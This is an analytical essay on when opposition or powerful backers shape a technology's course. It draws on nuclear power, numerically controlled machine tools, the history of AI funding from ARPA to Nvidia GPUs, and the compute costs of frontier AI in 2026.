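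The clearest difference between the technologies that continued despite opposition and those that opponents held back is who stood to benefit. Where the technology continued, the people doing the work could expect to collect much of the benefit themselves, whether in money, privacy or military power, while in the other cases most of it would have gone to other people. Visibility separates the two groups almost as well, because the work that opponents held back was generally harder to hide. Nobody can build a nuclear reactor in secret or win approval for a vaccine without explaining how they tested it.

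Six cases are too few to show which feature matters most, particularly since AI Impacts chose its three because somebody had resisted them. The groups also look different depending on whether success means ending an activity in one country or worldwide. Germany ended nuclear power at home, but China and India kept building reactors. China probably stopped more than half of its Bitcoin mining, at least for a time, but mining continued elsewhere. Of the six technologies, only geoengineering has so far remained almost unused everywhere.

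Scientists seem to have the most influence while a field is small. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) looked for cases in which private actors had restrained themselves with little government involvement, and found only six that somewhat resembled AI development. In one, Leo Szilard and other physicists tried in 1939 to keep fission research secret. In another, biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on limits to genetic engineering. Such efforts were more likely when the field was small, the danger was obvious, journals or large companies supported them, and the government seemed ready to step in otherwise. Geoengineering was a very small field before 2006. Cryptography was also small in the early 1990s, but many cryptographers thought the export rules were the danger.

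### How common is restraint?

There may be many more cases like these. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that looked promising. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons to scatter radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, much as Ottoman printers may have feared a ban that did not exist.

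Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because weapons that were built are much better known than weapons that were not. When people hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that its sponsors would have raced to finish it if it had looked feasible.

Sometimes that assumption is correct. Maas says early electric cars lost ground around 1900 because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries stored too little energy. A lead-acid battery stores at most about 40 watt-hours per kilogram, while petrol stores about 12,000. Even if an engine wastes four fifths of the energy in its fuel, a kilogram of petrol delivers about 60 times as much as a kilogram of battery. More demand for electric cars might have led to more spending on batteries, so the cultural and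 technical causes are hard to separate completely. But batteries took most of a century to become good enough for long journeys, and a different idea of masculinity seems unlikely to have removed most of that delay.

Some of Maas's other examples have similar problems. Project West Ford put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better. The Japanese shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms was closer to strict control, and Japan kept many guns throughout the period. Maas accepts that costs, technical doubts and political infighting explain some of his cases, and he presents them as candidates for further study. He finds treaties, public opinion or sincere concern about risk in only a few.

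His list also has the same limitation as the early lists of multiple inventions. It proves that restraint is possible, but it cannot show how common restraint is without a count of the promising technologies that people went on to build. Many of the cases concern only one or two countries, so they do not show that the world as a whole had to wait.

The list is more useful as a guide to which technologies are easiest to give up. Maas thinks unilateral restraint was more likely when a project took many years, had an uncertain result and produced nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features weaker or absent in AI. Nuclear-powered aircraft had most of these features. The US Air Force spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars on them, and the engine had no airline customers. When President Kennedy cancelled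 the programme in 1961, nobody else in the country took it up.

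## When do the incentives of the powerful explain a technology's course?

President Kennedy could cancel the nuclear-powered aircraft at little risk because no rival was flying one. Tsar Alexander II had less freedom to refuse railways, since Russia had just lost a war. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, made this kind of pressure from rivals the centre of a 2015 paper on technological determinism. He discussed the theory again in a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin.

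Dafoe objects that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse. He treats it as a family of claims, some of them easy to accept. One is that people build political aims into physical things, as when the planners of Paris laid out straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach rioters. Another is Hughes's idea of momentum. A third, from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is that unintended consequences leave societies drifting, so that neither choice nor any fixed logic decides where they end up. Dafoe adds military–economic adaptationism, the claim that competition for wealth and security pushes societies towards the technologies that work best and weeds out the societies that refuse them.

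### How competition overrides preferences

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study single projects closely tend to find human choices and accidents, while those who study centuries tend to find regular patterns. He thinks both can be right. Somebody who watches ripples on a pond will explain them by the wind, and somebody who measures tides will explain them by the Moon. Before Newton, the second observer had a reliable pattern but no idea how the Moon could move the sea. Determinists have had the same trouble. Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of MIT teaching slides from 2024, lists the lack of a mechanism as the main challenge to strict determinism. (The challenge to constructivists is to say how technology differs from any other social phenomenon.)

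Dafoe's proposed mechanism is competition between societies. People can build what they like on a small scale, but a way of life needs resources to last and to spread. If one society uses a new technology to become richer or stronger, its neighbours must eventually copy it or lose resources to it. This doesn't require many wars, because leaders try to foresee what would happen if they fell behind. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than crash one plane after another.

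A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of the competition. Suppose that a share p of societies would prefer to refuse a technology, and that in each decade competition conquers or converts a fraction s of those still refusing. After t decades, the share still refusing is

p(1 − s)ᵗ

If p is 30 percent, about 25 percent of societies are still refusing after a century when s is 2 percent, but fewer than 1 percent are when s is 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it helps to separate incentives from preferences. Incentives are the rewards and penalties that come with a position, whoever holds it, while preferences are what a particular ruler or company wants. When competition is strong, the incentives of the powerful explain why a technology spread. The preferences of any one ruler explain very little, because a ruler who refused the technology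 would have given in or been replaced by someone who accepted it. Preferences can matter for centuries when competition is weak.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, whose long restrictions on guns and foreign contact ended after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Its commander, Matthew Perry, demonstrated the cannon on his steamships and promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed before a new government set out to modernise the country. Dafoe overstates when he says the Japanese forgot how to make guns. But the timing fits his theory well, because the sea had protected Japan's rulers from the consequences of these restrictions until steam warships could cross it.

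The machine gun had a similar history in European armies. According to Lin-Greenberg's slides, it offended officers who believed in the ideal of the gentleman soldier, and the landowning elite resisted it even after armies had used it in colonial wars. This resistance ended with the First World War.

Another of Dafoe's examples fits less well. He says Britain kept its local electricity systems, which suited its politics, until the costs became excessive in the Second World War. But Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926. The main reason seems to have been cost, rather than an imminent military threat.

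Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, following the spread of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, through nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. Countries adopted technologies faster when power was divided among more states and more slowly when a few states held most of it. Governments' efforts to promote new technology were also related to worries about foreign competition. This supports Dafoe, but less strongly than the study's 90,000 observations suggest. The balance of world power is the same for every country in a given year and has shifted only a few times since 1820, so the study has far fewer independent tests than observations. Trade and finance also changed in the same periods and could explain some of the difference in adoption.

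The study also measures the adoption of technologies, not their invention. Milner and Solstad note that seven countries accounted for about 84 percent of the world's research spending in 1995, and that nearly all the others import most of their technology. Competition could explain why 150 countries bought tractors without explaining why anyone invented them. Domestic interests can also matter. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbies have an effect equivalent to half the observed variation in how technologies spread.

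Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined, but he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still moves governments. That fear can have as much effect when it is mistaken as when it is accurate. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) notes that Albert Einstein's 1939 letter about German uranium research helped start the Manhattan Project, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. In such cases competition is only part of the explanation, because somebody first had to persuade the government that the rival existed.

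### Relevant groups and missing ones

Pinch and Bijker, whose history of the bicycle is the standard constructivist example, work in the opposite direction, from the people involved to the machine. They identify the relevant social groups, each made up of people who share an understanding of what an object is for, and the problem each group has with it. The same object can be a success for one group and a failure for another. Disagreement over the design ends when the groups stop seeing a problem, either because a design has solved it or because they have come to see the design as a solution to a different problem.

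Pinch and Bijker's best illustration is the air-filled tyre. Its makers offered it in the late 1880s as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and they ridiculed the fat tyres until riders who used them began to win races. Pinch and Bijker took this as evidence that the tyre's meaning had changed from a cure for vibration to a way to go faster. It is also a small example of Dafoe's mechanism, since a racer who refused the new tyres would have kept losing, whatever he thought of them.

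Winner complained that this method leaves out power. A researcher who lists the groups that took part in designing a machine will miss the people nobody consulted, such as the workers who had to operate it. Powerful groups can also keep some possibilities from being discussed at all, which leaves few records for the researcher to study. He also thought constructivists lost interest once a design had settled, which is when most people begin to live with its consequences.

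Winner's objection to the constructivists was that some people have far more say than others about which technological path everyone takes. He was not defending the view that technology runs itself. In a later essay, which Technology and Society quotes, he contrasted the constructivists' many branching points with the belief, held "just about everywhere else", that people can only scramble to keep up with technical change. His objection is an empirical claim, so an analyst needs a way to check it in a given case.

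### Five tests

1. Is the cost beyond the weak? If a bicycle shop can pay for a working version, powerful actors may shape what happens later but are not needed at the start. The answer can change from one stage to the next, as it did for aircraft.

2. Is the backer replaceable? If a rival would have stepped in within a year, the backer's own wishes explain at most a year of the timing. The incentives that it shared with its rival may explain much more.

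3. Can the backer capture the value? An actor has little reason to pay for benefits that go to everyone else. What counts is the value that it expected when it made the decision, even if the expectation turned out to be wrong.

4. Did the technology move when interests moved? If a ministry's priorities change and work speeds up, slows down or changes direction soon afterwards, the ministry probably had some influence. If the work carries on as before, it probably had little.

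5. Did the technology fare differently where interests differed? Countries with similar knowledge and different rulers, employers or unions come closest to a controlled comparison.

Cost, replaceability and capture of value show whether a powerful actor had the means and motive to affect a technology, but only changes over time and differences between places show whether the actor did.

### Who wanted automated machine tools?

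The historian David Noble made one of the most detailed arguments that powerful interests chose a design. His *Social Choice in Machine Design* describes two ways of automating machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts, after the Second World War. With record-playback, a machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made a part by hand, then repeated them. General Electric built such a system in 1946–47. With numerical control, a programmer described the part's shape mathematically and converted the description into instructions for the cutting tool. The skill needed for record-playback stayed on the shop floor, while numerical control let managers move much of it to an office.

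Between 1949 and 1959, the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed numerical control. The military spent $62 million on development alone. The engineers assumed the programming would be trivial because they did not realise how much unwritten knowledge machinists had. The machines performed poorly and cost too much for small private firms. Yet numerical control became the standard, and record-playback almost disappeared from metal cutting.

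In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble challenged the idea that technology develops independently of society. He argued that the Air Force, universities and large corporations shaped numerically controlled machine tools to suit themselves, and that managers liked the technology because they hoped it would free them from relying on skilled, unionised machinists. He also rejected comparisons between technological change and natural selection, since he thought the technologies that survived often had the most powerful backers rather than the best performance. The book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology.

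The technical explanation is that numerical control could do things that record-playback could not. The Air Force wanted fast aircraft with large, precisely curved parts, some of them cut from a single block of metal. Record-playback repeats a machinist's movements, so it cannot accurately produce a shape that no machinist can cut accurately by hand. With numerical control, a programmer can also correct a number without making the whole part again. Even by Noble's account, record-playback had technical shortcomings at first. But most metal parts are much simpler than a jet's wing panel, and the needs of aircraft makers do not explain why other factories followed them.

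Noble has a strong case on cost. No small company could have paid for numerical control in the 1950s, and the technology's early customers were mostly aircraft firms working for the military. Record-playback did not need government support, although it began at one of the largest companies in America.

The Air Force was harder to replace in 1949 than it would have been later. Ferranti in Britain and Fujitsu in Japan were building numerically controlled tools by the mid-1950s, but news of MIT's work had already spread, so their efforts were not fully independent. By the 1970s microprocessors had made the controls far cheaper, and ordinary manufacturers could have developed them for ordinary customers. The Air Force may therefore have brought numerical control forward by ten or twenty years, but it is much less likely that the world would still lack it without the Air Force.

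It is harder to say what the managers gained. B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan tool-and-die company, replied to James Fallows's review of Noble's book in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner agrees with Noble that aircraft companies had separated programming from cutting, but says that aerospace had fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines in use. He calls numerical control mainly the tool of the job shop, a small firm that makes parts to order, and says that it increased workers' skills there. His letter doesn't refute Noble's claim about motives, since managers in 1955 may have expected a degree of control that they never got. But it suggests that their wish for control cannot explain why small firms later bought the machines.

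The timing also suggests that the interests of the military and managers explain the early years of numerical control well but its later spread poorly. The technology advanced when the Air Force decided to pay for it, at a time when few private customers wanted it. It later spread to small firms after its price fell, without a matching change in what the military or the managers wanted.

Comparisons between places suggest that interests affected how people used the machines more than which machines they used. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, where the union was strong, machinists edited the programs themselves, but they still used numerical control rather than record-playback. Record-playback did succeed in paint spraying. In the late 1960s Trallfa, a Norwegian wheelbarrow maker, built a spraying robot that a painter taught by guiding its arm. Spraying requires fluid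 movements that are hard to describe in numbers, but it doesn't require the precision needed to cut a jet's wing. That record-playback succeeded where it suited the work, without an air force's backing, favours the technical explanation of its failure in metal cutting.

Fallows came to a similar view of the book. He praised Noble's careful history of how numerical control was introduced, but he was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and strips them of their skills. There is good evidence that Air Force money determined when numerical control arrived and made the early machines so elaborate, but much weaker evidence that managers' wish for control defeated a workable rival technology.

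### Who benefited, and who chose the cases?

The argument about managers is weak partly because it relies on who gained. Powerful actors gain from most successful technologies, including those they did nothing to bring about, because they can afford to buy them and have them adapted. To use invented figures, suppose that an analyst starts with a 50 percent chance that managers' wishes decided a design, and that managers gain from 95 percent of the designs their wishes decided and 80 percent of the rest. Finding that they gained raises the chance only to 54 percent. Finding that a design changed when managers' wishes did can be much more informative. If that happened with 60 percent of the designs their wishes decided and 15 percent of the rest, finding such a change would raise the chance from 50 to 80 percent. The real figures would be hard to estimate.

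A well-known story about New York, which Dafoe repeats as an allegation, has the same flaw. In that story, the planner Robert Moses built the bridges over his parkways too low for buses, to keep poor and black residents away from the beaches. Buses were not allowed on the parkways anyway, so the low bridges would have made little difference. Moses may well have been glad to keep these residents out, but the bridges may have been low for reasons of cost or appearance.

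It is just as easy to go wrong by choosing cases according to how they ended. Suppose a historian studies 50 successful technologies and finds that 40 had powerful backers. This looks impressive until somebody counts the failures, as in this invented example:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a powerful backer | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Without one | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Backers made no difference in this case, but a historian who studied only successes could not have known that. Such studies leave out failures such as Langley's aeroplane and the nuclear-powered aircraft, both of which had powerful backers.

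Determinists make the same mistake. Dafoe looked for a society that had rejected a useful technology and later suffered for it, and he says that few cases are as clean as Japan's. A clean case can show how a mechanism works, but not how often it operates. To learn how often it does, we would have to count the societies that refused a technology and suffered no harm, which are much harder to find in the records.

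### Should premodern societies count?

The choice of cases also depends on which societies a historian considers. Matthijs Maas, who compiled the list of abandoned technologies, has also collected premodern societies that took surprising technical paths, such as the Marshall Islanders of the Pacific, who made navigation charts out of sticks. Determinists can reply that these were never real technological civilisations. In *No True Scotland* (2026), Maas argues that this reply risks making determinism impossible to refute, because its defenders can disqualify any society that took a different path.

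He finds problems with each of the usual criteria for a civilisation. If civilisations are defined as societies that had writing, roads and stone monuments, it is circular to say that they all converged on them. Requiring large projects excludes fewer societies than people think. One archaeologist estimates that the farmers who raised Silbury Hill in neolithic England spent at least as large a share of their resources on it as the United States was spending on its space programme in the 1970s. Lasting monuments are a poor guide because survival depends on the material. In the second century the Kushan empire built a wooden tower at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, and it eventually burned down completely. Military resilience doesn't work either, since societies with simpler technology sometimes defeated or outlasted empires.

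The most serious argument for excluding premodern cases is that industrial capitalism changed what drives technical change. Heilbroner, in a later essay that Maas quotes, wrote that an "economic force field" guides technical change in capitalist societies. He thought historians could therefore say much more about its path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome, where it looks more accidental. If he was right, an example from Rome or the Marshall Islands is weak evidence about what a modern company can refuse to build.

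Maas replies that the break was less sharp than this suggests. The historian Peter Perdue, answering Heilbroner, pointed out that agrarian societies were not static. Their slower pace can help researchers, because the effects of one invention have time to appear before the next one arrives. Historians also disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Which earlier technologies matter depends on whether the cause was coal or the printing press, and if it was a culture of improvement, earlier technical choices may hardly matter at all. Maas concludes that historians should include premodern cases and judge each on its merits, although he agrees that recent cases can often teach more.

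He is right that such cases should be admitted as evidence, but Heilbroner's objection still affects how much weight they deserve. They are good evidence that more than one technical path is possible and that a society can follow an unusual one for a long time, but poor evidence of how long it could do so under outside pressure from trade, investors and armies.

Dafoe's theory offers a better basis for weighing cases than their date, namely how strong the competition was and how quickly it could reach the people concerned. By that standard, Tokugawa Japan was sheltered even though it lasted into the age of steam, while the small states of ancient Greece were exposed because they were constantly at war with their neighbours. A modern country can also be sheltered from one kind of competition and exposed to another. If Britain declines a new technology, it has little reason to fear invasion,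 but its companies may still lose customers.

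## How far did AI research depend on powerful backers?

Governments have raised and cut their funding for artificial intelligence several times since the 1950s, so its history shows fairly well whether the research changed when its backers' interests did. It also lets us compare two approaches that received unequal funding. Symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for a computer to follow, got most of the public money for about thirty years. Neural networks, which learn from examples, got much less, yet nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks.

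### From a summer workshop to the Pentagon

The first funding for AI research was private. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues, including Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on machine intelligence at Dartmouth College. The foundation gave $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). IBM encouraged the early work, but around 1960 an internal report advised the company against broad support for AI.

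By then the armed forces were paying for most of the research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic, ran on a computer that the US Air Force had funded at RAND, its think tank. At MIT, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine from a military-funded electronics laboratory.

The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing. Each year, one ARPA project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million budget on AI, roughly a hundred times the Rockefeller grant. ARPA also built up large groups at Stanford and at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Newell recalled that such an effort "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

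It is less clear that the military decided what the researchers worked on. ARPA's managers justified AI by its uses in command and control, but they set few specific objectives. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh calls the founders "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. He thinks they relied on a few rich sponsors because they needed large computers, worked in a handful of laboratories and had no product to sell.

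ARPA would have been hard to replace in the 1960s. IBM had lost interest, and the National Science Foundation, the main civilian agency, made few grants for computing research. A few AI programs existed before ARPA paid for any, but without its money the field would probably have stayed small for much longer.

### The cuts of the 1970s

Machine translation lost its American funding first, after a government-sponsored panel issued a damning report in 1966. Work continued abroad, and by 1977 a Canadian system was translating weather forecasts between English and French. In the late 1980s IBM returned to the problem with statistical methods and got much better results.

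In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding basic research that had no direct military use. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973. The National Research Council found that ARPA's funding for the three main AI laboratories hardly fell, but the agency began to demand more reports and practical results.

Britain's cut is more famous. The Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent opinion of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his opinion as that of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. Agar found in the archives that Lighthill's expenses covered 39 days at £12.60 a day (*What is science for?*, 2020).

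Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain. He rejected the work, particularly robotics, that was supposed to join them into a general science of intelligence. One reason was the combinatorial explosion. If a program chooses among 10 moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. McCarthy replied, in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, that most AI researchers would not recognise their field in Lighthill's categories.

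Agar shows that the council steered Lighthill before he began his report. Haigh goes further and says the council wanted a reason to stop funding Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's leading AI centre. If so, the report was partly a result of the decision to cut funding, rather than its cause.

Edinburgh's AI research survived, but in 1982 two of the council's advisers were still calling for a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". Some people left, including Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks. He earned his doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1978 and moved to California after struggling to find funding in Britain.

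After its own review, DARPA also moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. It also ended a speech recognition programme that had cost about $3 million a year from 1971 to 1976. Speech research continued at IBM, which hoped to sell more mainframes. James and Janet Baker, graduates of the DARPA programme, went to IBM in 1975 and later founded Dragon Systems. The company survived partly on new DARPA contracts and launched a successful dictation program in 1997. DARPA was therefore replaceable as a backer of speech recognition in the late 1970s, although its replacement was one of the world's largest companies.

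Haigh doubts that AI as a whole shrank. The main American association of AI researchers had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a weak measure, because joining costs little and the figures don't measure what members achieved. But the growth makes it unlikely that the cuts did much damage outside a few famous laboratories.

### The boom and bust of the 1980s

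Foreign competition revived funding for AI. In the early 1980s Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a plan to build intelligent computers, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford warned Americans that Japan would overtake them. Britain started its Alvey programme, and DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to Strategic Computing. Annual US federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

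Much of the excitement concerned expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. The computer maker DEC claimed to save more than $40 million a year with two related programs, one of which checked customers' orders. But as Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems by 1989, and few companies could afford that. Companies that sold special computers for Lisp, the main AI programming language, failed when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up.

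Government cuts can't have been the main cause of this collapse. Federal AI funding was higher in 1988 than in any of the previous four years, even though DARPA had abandoned its main project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987. Private customers gave up because the products disappointed them. DARPA then shifted to high-performance computing for much the same reason. Because the cut followed a failure, it is hard to say how much the lack of money contributed to the later decline.

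Attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999. Some work continued under other names, such as the rule-based software that companies sold as "business logic". Research on self-driving vehicles continued at Carnegie Mellon, and AI funding and publications kept rising in South Korea. DARPA returned in the 2000s with prizes for self-driving cars and a project on personal assistants that led to Apple's Siri (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020, *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

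Generous funding was not enough to make an approach work. Starting in the 1980s, Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down everyday human knowledge as rules. Haigh puts its early backing from an industrial consortium at more than $500 million. By 2017 Cyc had 24.5 million rules but was nowhere near general intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

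### How neural networks survived

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. The US Navy funded the best-known early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns, and by the 1980s AI textbooks had almost stopped mentioning neural networks.

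More layers removed the limitation, but researchers then needed a way to work out how each weight had contributed to an error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an answer called backpropagation, which several other people had found independently. It works backwards from the output to calculate how the error E changes with each weight w, and then changes the weight by

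−η × ∂E/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this over many examples gradually reduces the error.

In *Between the Booms*, Haigh describes how neural network research continued mostly outside the leading AI laboratories, in psychology and engineering departments and at Bell Laboratories. Bell's researchers, including Yann LeCun, used data from the US Postal Service to train networks to read handwritten digits, and banks were using the technology to read cheques by 1996. Neural networks were therefore less neglected than is usually thought. Hinton had by then left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence.

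The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which relies largely on government money, had helped bring him there in 1987. In 2004 it started a small programme on neural computation under his direction, and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal joined. CIFAR spent only a few hundred thousand dollars a year on the programme, which paid for meetings and some research. Universities and ordinary grants covered most of the salaries.

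CIFAR's support was probably useful, since few other funders wanted a programme devoted to neural networks. But Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, made similar progress outside the programme around the same time. In 2011 the group won a contest in recognising traffic signs, using neural networks that ran on graphics chips.

### Two graphics cards

In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained its 60 million weights in less than a week on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards for computer games that cost about $500 each.

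The cards cost about as much as the Wright brothers spent on their aeroplane, and much less after adjusting for inflation. Neither figure includes labour. Hinton had a university post, and public grants supported the group. A team led by Fei-Fei Li had collected the photographs and paid tens of thousands of online workers to label them.

The cards also came from an industry that no university could have built. Nvidia sold about $4 billion worth of products a year, mostly to people who wanted better graphics, and had spent years developing software that let programmers use its chips for other calculations. But this was hardly backing for AI, since Nvidia sold the same cards to anyone and gamers had paid for most of their development.

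A rough calculation shows how much the cards may have mattered. Suppose they trained networks k times as fast as ordinary processors of the same price, and that the speed of ordinary processors at a given price doubled every d years. Without the cards, training the same network would have become equally cheap about d × log₂k years later. With illustrative values of 10 for k and 2 for d, the delay is 6.6 years. A rich company need not have waited, since Google trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012. Without the cards, neural networks might have advanced almost as soon, but only at a few large firms.

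### Did the hardware choose the winner?

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can also look like a failure for years because no suitable machine exists. Neural networks fit this argument well. They need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, which graphics chips can do in parallel, and backpropagation was well known for 26 years before AlexNet was trained on those chips.

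But neural networks lacked large datasets as well as suitable hardware. Bell Laboratories worked on special chips for them in the 1980s, when nobody had a collection of labelled pictures as large as ImageNet. Symbolic AI lost out even though it had computers designed for it. Hooker's claim is also difficult to test, because nobody knows which neglected ideas would have succeeded on other hardware.

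Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that a good match between an idea and the hardware speeds up work on that idea while holding back others.

Hooker's argument has become more relevant to powerful actors since 2012. Gamers had no preference among AI methods, but the companies that now design and buy AI chips do. If those chips suit one kind of model, researchers pay more to test other kinds. The companies can then influence which ideas succeed without forbidding any of them.

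### The move to industry

AlexNet's creators soon sold their three-person company to Google for $44 million, after Microsoft, Baidu and a start-up called DeepMind had also bid for it. With four bidders, no single firm's support was essential, but the researchers still joined one of the largest companies in the world.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the wider shift toward industry in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023). Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of new American PhDs in AI went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. In 2021 industry's models had on average 29 times as many weights as academic ones.

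Later figures also show industry's share growing, although they measure slightly different things. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimate that companies' share of the computing power in large AI clusters grew from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Their data cover only a minority of the world's clusters.

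These shares show who builds large models, but the ideas behind the models can come from elsewhere. In 2014, Bengio's group in Montreal introduced attention, a method that lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Three years later, Google researchers made it the basis of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The main ideas behind neural networks came from many small groups with modest public support, and probably did not depend on any one backer. The first working AI programs, in the 1950s, needed a computer that only a government or a large firm could provide, but in 2012 a student could go to a shop and buy the equipment needed for a breakthrough. AI relied heavily on ARPA to grow into a large academic field in the 1960s. Since 2012, its growth has depended on large companies, because the most capable models now cost far more than a university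 can afford.

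## Which routes to advanced AI need a powerful backer?

Advanced AI here means systems that do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The cost of today's most capable models determines who can build such systems only if they turn out to be larger versions of those models. Some people expect instead that a government will take over the work, that somebody will find a much cheaper algorithm, that neuroscientists will copy a human brain, or that AI systems will do the remaining research. These routes need different scarce inputs, so a backer who is essential to one may be irrelevant to another.

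### Making present models larger

A company that wants to train larger models needs chips, and electricity to run them, in quantities that very few can buy. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the data centers' capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

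Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies, which includes SpaceX's planned $88 billion. The spending is beginning to strain even these firms. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had a negative free cash flow of $45 billion in the third quarter. A year earlier they had $36 billion left over after investment.

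Much of this equipment serves customers or does work unrelated to the best models, and a single training run costs far less than a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of produced Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of two Chinese companies' models by assuming that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3 and that the chip reaches 15 to 35 percent of its top speed. Applying the middle of those ranges to Grok 4 gives a cost of about $1.3 billion, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

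Being the first to develop an advanced model costs several times more than the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. Anthropic's total compute bill, which includes serving its customers, was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

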